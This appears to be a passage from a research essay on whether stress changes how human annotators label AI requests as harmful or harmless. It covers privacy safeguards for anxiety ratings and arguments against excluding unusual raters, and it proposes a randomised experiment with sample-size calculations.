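A record of when someone felt anxious is sensitive, especially if her employer holds it. Annotators should know why the developer wants anxiety ratings and be free to refuse without losing pay or work. Analysts could keep the ratings apart from names and performance records, give managers only averages for large groups, and delete individual answers after a fixed period. These precautions also improve the data, since an annotator who fears dismissal has reason to report that she is calm. Some annotators will still skip the question, and the most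 stressed may be the most likely to do so.

The evidence does not justify excluding anxious annotators altogether, because nobody has shown that anxiety makes harmlessness labels less accurate, and one session is too short to identify a person whose threshold has shifted. Screening would also punish people for distress that the work may have caused. It could make the team more permissive, as could losing annotators who quit in distress.

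Excluding people for unusual ratings carries a similar risk. Mishra and colleagues found that Latinx and East Asian groups ordered severity least consistently when compared with trained experts, while Black groups scored lowest when compared with the rest of the crowd. They warn against using their measures to exclude groups. A low score can reflect the choice of standard as much as the quality of the rater. When a rater's threshold is unusual, it is safer to examine the items behind it and change the schedule, the rule or the training.

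### The missing experiment

These controls can't show whether stress changes harmlessness labels, because stress isn't randomly assigned in ordinary work. An experiment could randomly assign experienced annotators to a mild stressor, such as the mock interview with mental arithmetic, or to a calm version of the same tasks. Both groups would then label the same 40 harmless and 40 harmful requests in random order, using the same written policy. The requests could sound alarming without being graphic, so that reading them caused little distress.

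The main outcomes would be false alarms and misses, which together can distinguish a lower threshold from a loss of sensitivity. The stressor should be unrelated to the annotators' jobs, and both groups should face the same penalty for each type of error. Otherwise, incentives could change along with stress, as they did for the police officers facing the cannon.

The number of annotators depends on the size of the effect. To compare two error rates p₁ and p₂ at the 5% significance level with 80% power, each group needs about

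n = [1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent judgments, where p̄ is the average of the two rates. For false alarm rates of 24.2% and 15.9%, which correspond to thresholds of 0.7 and 1.0, n is about 364.

However, judgments by the same person are not independent. If each annotator judges m harmless requests and the correlation between her judgments is ρ, the required number of judgments is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With m = 40 and ρ = 0.05, the factor is 2.95, so each group needs about 1,075 judgments, or 27 annotators. By the same calculation, detecting the matching fall in misses, from 15.9% to 9.7%, takes 34 annotators per group, or 68 in total.

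| Change to detect | Correlation ρ | Annotators per group |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms rise from 15.9% to 24.2% | 0.05 | 27 |
| Misses fall from 15.9% to 9.7% | 0.05 | 34 |
| False alarms rise from 15.9% to 24.2% | 0.10 | 45 |
| False alarms rise from 15.9% to 18.4% | 0.05 | 255 |

The last row corresponds to a shift of only 0.1 in the threshold. The value of ρ is an assumption, and a pilot study should check it. Recruiting more annotators helps more than giving each annotator more requests. Even with unlimited requests per annotator, the first comparison would need about 18 annotators in each group. A calm session beforehand, with different requests, would let the researchers compare each annotator with herself and might reduce the number of annotators they need.

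Cortisol rises slowly, so annotators could judge half of the requests immediately after the stressor and the rest near the cortisol peak. At the pace of Park and colleagues' control group, 80 requests would take about 14 minutes. The researchers should analyze all participants in their assigned groups, including those whose cortisol did not rise. They should set the rules for excluding careless participants in advance and should not exclude anyone for false alarms on the test items.

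The experiment could also test the effect of penalties by warning half of each group that they would lose money for misses. If stress matters only when annotators fear punishment for a miss, it should change only the warned annotators' labels. Detecting a difference in stress's effect between warned and unwarned annotators would take roughly 270 people, about four times as many as detecting a main effect of the same size.

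With 68 annotators, the 95% interval for the change in the false-alarm rate would extend almost five percentage points in either direction. A null result could therefore rule out the rise from 15.9% to 24.2%, but not a rise to 18.4%, which would add about 23 false alarms for every 900 harmless requests.
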